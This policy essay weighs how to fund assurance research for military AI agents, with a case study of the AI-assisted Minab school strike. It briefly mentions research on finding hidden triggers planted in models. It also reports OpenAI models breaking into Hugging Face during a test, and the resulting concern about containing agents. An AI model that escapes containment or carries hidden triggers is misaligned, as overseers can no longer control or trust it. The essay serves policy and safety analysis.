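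The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes another proposal, which is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But their sponsors are often the defence agencies that want the systems. Long fixed terms, several funders and a right to report bad results to Congress would help. These protections cost little, and without them a new evaluator may be no more independent than a developer's own staff.

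### Six ways to pay

| Method | Who pays | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Taxpayers, in advance | Basic research with no clear route to success | Many projects fail |
| Prizes | Taxpayers, after success | Problems where judges can recognise a solution | Teams need money to get started |
| Shared test facilities | Taxpayers, perhaps with user fees | Cyber ranges and other costly equipment | Developers may train models on the tests |
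| Purchase conditions | The army, through the price | Evidence about one product | The supplier may keep the method |
| Levy on developers | AI companies and their customers | Audits, and research that helps the whole industry | Companies may oppose it or avoid it |
| Liability | Whoever caused the harm | Civilian products with victims who can sue | Hardly works for secret attacks |

Grants suit open-ended work such as the search for hidden triggers, and Kraprayoon favours small, fast ones. He cites an earlier National Science Foundation scheme in which more than 10% of projects were linked to transformative results, which would be a good rate even if the other projects produced nothing. He estimates that a fellowship programme, including a budget for fast grants, would cost about $40 million a year.

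Prizes let teams choose their own methods, which fits the Air Force evidence, and the government pays nothing if everyone fails. But the risk of losing can deter teams from entering. If ten equally good teams compete for $5 million, each has a 10% chance of winning, so entering is worth $500,000 on average. A team that needs $1 million for the work should stay out unless it wants the publicity. Someone also has to define success. In a contest to find hidden triggers, judges could plant some in a set of models and reward the team that finds the most. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggested that Britain spend £50 million on payments of this general kind. Their example was a £10 million prize for ways to prove facts about a model without revealing its private data.

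A shared facility saves each programme from building its own range. A draft House bill would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Part of any such range would have to stay secret to keep its tests out of models' training data.

Purchase conditions are an army's most direct tool. It can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier provides test records, access to the model's weights and the right to reuse any new test method. It can also promise to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet, such as a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate, if somebody builds one to an agreed standard. Such a promise gives companies the market that DARPA says is missing.

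A small levy could raise a lot of money. If developers spent $100 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, more than the rough estimate of what the US government now openly spends on assurance research. Garcia and Siegel Singh would make their fee voluntary, which makes it easier to introduce but lets the least careful companies stay out. A compulsory levy would also address much of the complaint that public funding rewards the companies creating the risk.

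Liability is the weakest of the six for offensive systems. It works by making careless companies pay their victims, but the hospital in the commander's example may never learn who broke its server, and even if it did, a foreign court would be unlikely to give it the records. American courts also tend to protect contractors who built what the government specified. Even without secrecy, it may be unclear who is responsible when several agents cause harm together, as Kraprayoon notes.

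### Two proposals in Congress

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced on 3 December 2025, is before the US Congress. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to start two kinds of prize competition within 270 days of becoming law. One would be for interpretability research relevant to widely used AI products, and the other for models that resist attack in at least one high-risk use in government or industry. The department would then report to Congress on the lessons learned and the remaining gaps.

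The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year for both competitions and the cost of running them. A September 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* shows the bill still in committee, with no further activity recorded. Representative August Pfluger has introduced a House version, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). That report appeared on 30 September, the last day of the first fiscal year that the Senate bill was meant to fund.

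ARI calls the bill a first step, and it is a small one. Its competitions could produce assurance methods that work on the commercial model inside an attack agent. But the bill doesn't require Homeland Security to consult the Defense Department, so the competitions might never address the problems specific to offensive systems. San Angelo LIVE! reports that the bill's sponsors developed it with technology companies, which have an interest in prizes for making their products easier to trust.

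The other proposal was closer to the commander's needs. In 2025 Senator Brian Schatz submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Record printed under the heading *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*. It would have given DARPA 90 days to identify basic research that would allow better tests of AI models before use, and to start work on it. The research included detecting hidden behaviours that could compromise a mission and protecting hardware from tampering. DARPA would have shared the results with other scientists unless they were classified or harmful to national security, and reported to Congress within a year.

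The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for a vote without scheduling one. It is unclear whether senators took it up. It applied to the fiscal 2026 bill, so unless they adopted it then, a supporter would have to offer it again. AI Forge has since done part of what Schatz wanted. The most useful part of a new version would be the duty to share results and report to Congress, which would continue even if DARPA lost interest. The new version would also need a budget, because the original authorised no money.

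## Whether to pay before incidents occur

A legislator who accepts that the public should pay for assurance research must still decide whether to fund it now or wait until failures show which tools armies need most.

### Reasons to start early

DARPA's SABER and CLARA research programmes each take two years, and funders have to budget for such work before it starts. In 2026, researchers who described highly autonomous cyber agents extrapolated from earlier trends and guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. The UK institute's measurements suggest that progress has since sped up. If Congress funded a two-year project in the fiscal 2028 budget, the results would arrive in late 2029 at the earliest, when armies might already be using the agents.

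Some harm is also permanent. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the commander's agent, and a better test a year later cannot help a patient who died because a hospital's server failed.

Armed forces find it hard to change a system once they depend on it. The main US database of potential targets dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

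Finally, governments tend to spend badly in a crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, the US airport security agency paid about $30 million for 207 machines that blew air at passengers to detect traces of explosives. Earlier tests had suggested that the machines were unreliable in airports, but the agency installed about half of them and soon gave up on them. Some hurried spending after the attacks was worthwhile. Reinforced cockpit doors were cheap and sensible, but airlines already knew how to build them. Nobody yet knows how to find a hidden trigger in a large model, so emergency funding after an incident could not buy a ready method.

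### Reasons to wait

An attack agent can fail in at least five ways. If a funder splits its money equally among them and one turns out to cause nearly all the harm, the funder will have spent four-fifths of its money on the others.

Waiting can also make the same work much cheaper, as it did with software proofs once Claude could write them. A ministry that hired experts to write such proofs by hand in 2024 would have paid far more than one that waited two years. But Claude needed a proof checker, and researchers had spent decades developing those, often with public money. Funding the checkers early was a better investment than funding individual proofs early would have been.

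A standard written too soon can entrench a poor method. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computers. The criteria were designed mainly for machines that many users shared, but computers were about to become networked. In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned one of the book's ratings only for a machine with no network connection, while most offices used it on a network.

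Other needs are more certain. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes how the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after 2022, then eliminated their positions under Hegseth. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. Even at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress allows for a technical employee, all 166 would cost about $58 million a year. A legislator with $100 million could reasonably restore those jobs before funding research with an unknown chance of success.

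### What the programme would have to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs $100 million a year and reduces the chance of a $10 billion loss. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

Let *r* be the amount by which the programme would cut the yearly probability of the loss if all its work stayed useful, and let *u* be the share that does stay useful. The programme breaks even when

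*r* × *u* × $10 billion = $100 million.

If all the work stays useful, *r* has to be one percentage point. If half becomes obsolete, *r* has to be two points.

How hard it is to cut the annual chance of the loss by one percentage point depends on how high that chance is. If it is 10%, the programme has to remove a tenth of the risk. If it is 2%, the programme has to remove half. If it is 0.5%, no programme could justify its cost by preventing this loss alone, because even removing all the risk would be a cut of only half a point. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability for offensive AI systems, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to fund the programme.

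The calculation so far leaves out what a funder might learn by waiting. If *r* is three points and half the work becomes obsolete, the programme prevents $150 million of expected loss a year, for a net gain of $50 million. If a year of experience showed which failures matter and so raised the useful share of the work from 50% to 80%, the programme would prevent $240 million a year, for a net gain of $140 million.

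| Choice | Gain in first year | Gain in each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and never change course | $50 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Wait a year, learn, then start | 0 | $140 million | $560 million |
| Start now and change course after a year | $50 million | $140 million | $610 million |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | $50 million | $200 million |

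The information is worth $90 million a year for four years, or $360 million in total, and waiting for it costs $50 million. Waiting is therefore much better than starting a programme that cannot change its first plan. Starting a programme that can change course is better still, because it can use the same information without giving up the first year.

The result depends mostly on whether the programme can change direction. AI Forge probably can, because its projects are short and DARPA keeps revising its list of challenges, but a certification standard probably can't once contractors have built their products around it. Even a flexible programme should wait if almost all of the first year's work would be wasted. If only 10% of that work were useful, the programme would lose $70 million in the first year and finish with $490 million, compared with $560 million if it waited. A funder worried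 about this could start with a much smaller programme.

Whether a funder should wait to learn which failures matter also depends on where that information will come from. If it comes from research, a funder who waits for it is waiting for work that nobody is paying for. Waiting to learn from an accident means accepting the harm the accident causes.

### Three precedents

The response to the Morris worm is a fairly good precedent for waiting until an incident occurs before paying. The worm, a self-copying program, began to spread across the internet on 2 November 1988 and infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those connected. The attack revealed that administrators had no central place to report such incidents or get advice. Within weeks, DARPA had funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks, and other countries later copied it.

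DARPA could act quickly partly because the Defense Department had been funding a software institute at the university since 1984. Setting up a response centre after the first disaster worked well, but the centre mostly dealt with attacks after they began and did little about flawed software already installed. One of the worm's methods was to exploit a program's failure to stop incoming data from exceeding the memory reserved for it. A study for the US Air Force had described this kind of flaw in 1972. In 2001 a worm called Code Red used another such flaw to infect about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

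The history of nuclear weapon safety gives more support to early funding. American designers were working on safety well before the accidents of the 1960s. One aim was to prevent a nuclear explosion if a crash or fire set off a bomb's conventional explosive at a single point. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosive in some of their bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

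Electrical safety was weaker. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a safety engineer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, later concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In March 1968, two months after the Greenland crash, the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. Sandia developed a better electrical safety system, which first entered service in 1977. The accidents helped to produce a clear standard, but by about 1990, more than twenty years after it was set, only around half of the US stockpile had the new system.

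Post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, received funding before any known disaster. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most common methods for exchanging secret keys. NIST invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, when no publicly known machine was large enough to do this.

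NIST also avoided choosing a standard too early. It ran an open competition over several rounds, and in 2022 researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had made SIKE a standard in 2017, governments might have spent years installing it. Most of the expense is in replacing the old encryption, which the White House estimated in 2024 would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over a decade, not counting national security systems.

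This is an encouraging precedent, although nobody can yet show that the programme prevented a loss. The researchers also had an easier task than those working on AI assurance, because Shor had identified the attack they needed to prepare for. ARI cites the Human Genome Project as another precedent, but it is better evidence that governments can create public goods than that they should prepare for accidents early.

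The nuclear and encryption cases suggest that early research is most valuable when the systems it protects will be hard to replace. An army can replace a cyber agent in minutes if it has a better one, because the agent is only a file, but the databases, contracts and habits around it take much longer to change.

### The school in Minab

By the end of 2026, it was too late to act before any incident. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and the United States had used AI on a very large scale to help choose targets in its war with Iran.

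The main tool was the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It could also suggest which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

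On that first day, 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

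*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public account of the causes therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials, and some of it may be wrong.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. New walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

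Reports differ on whether the military's software warned that the intelligence was out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, in a rush to supply targets, bypassed such warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag the stale intelligence and that it did not. Both accounts could be true if one part of the system warned that a record was old but Maven did not detect that it was wrong.

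Reports also differ on how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind the target list, which Central Command had built up over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets. Both accounts could be right, because Maven may have recommended a target that people had put on the list years earlier.

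Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Erfan, 2026). The headline of Erfan's article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is overstated, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion and its investigators reportedly found several causes.

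### Whether better tools would have prevented the strike

The Minab case resembles the hospital address in the commander's example. The record was presumably correct when it was written, but the site changed, so even a system that processed the record perfectly would have produced the wrong target. The table lists what might have caught each reported failure.

| Reported failure | What might have caught it | Was it available in February 2026? |
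|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note did not reach the target database | A link between the two systems | No, although it needed no new science |
| The images in use were about seven years old | A rule that blocks any target without a recent image | Warnings existed, but commanders reportedly bypassed them |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | A specialist with time to look | Mostly not: Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one |
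| Staff expected Maven to notice stale intelligence | A written list of what Maven checks, and a test of it | The test methods existed, but it is unclear whether anyone used them |

The last row is the closest to AI assurance. An assurance case for Maven would have had to specify who was responsible for checking that a record was current. If Palantir had said that Maven did not check this, the staff would have known to check it themselves. Testers could also have taken 100 sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, left the old records in place, and counted how many sites ended up on the strike list.

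Human checks would also have been feasible. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of one site, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three eight-hour days for 21 analysts. Albergotti suggests that even an internet search could have prevented the strike.

Better assurance practice would probably have saved the school without new research, if the reported causes are right and commanders had acted on the results. Crootof similarly concludes that the military already had the tools but lacked the commitment to use them. Minab is therefore a poor argument for spending $100 million a year on new methods, but a strong one for staff, current data and a rule that officers can't skip when they're in a hurry.

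Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplified existing failures, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. If 1% of the entries in a target list are wrong, an army that strikes 100 of them a day makes about one such mistake a day, and an army that strikes 1,000 makes about ten. Research could help with one part of this problem by finding ways to stop people from trusting a fast system more than they should.

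### Whether the money followed

Central Command responded by working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The changes suggest that such a check was feasible, but they don't prove that Maven was at fault, because a company may improve a product that worked as designed. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so the next user of an uncorrected record depends on somebody seeing the flag and acting on it.

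No new public money for assurance research can clearly be traced to the strike. The presidential memorandum in June provided none, and AI Forge grew out of a plan from 2025. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that the Pentagon planned to make Maven a "program of record", which would secure long-term funding for the targeting system. Some of that money may pay for checks, but the plan as reported does not require this. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

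The July break-in produced more public information than Minab did. OpenAI published a technical account of what went wrong, and the UK institute published one of its own incident. Funders now know that containing an agent during tests and keeping it within its limits are urgent problems. This weakens the argument that nobody knows which failures matter, at least for hacking agents.

After Minab, most of what investigators learned stayed inside the military. They submitted their report in April to Central Command, which restricted what they had learned from interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to examining failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

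The case for waiting assumes that funders learn from incidents. While the findings stay secret, the public has suffered the harm of an incident and researchers outside the military have learned little from it, which is close to the worst case in the break-even table. Congress could improve this at almost no cost by setting a deadline for the Pentagon to publish an unclassified account of any such strike.
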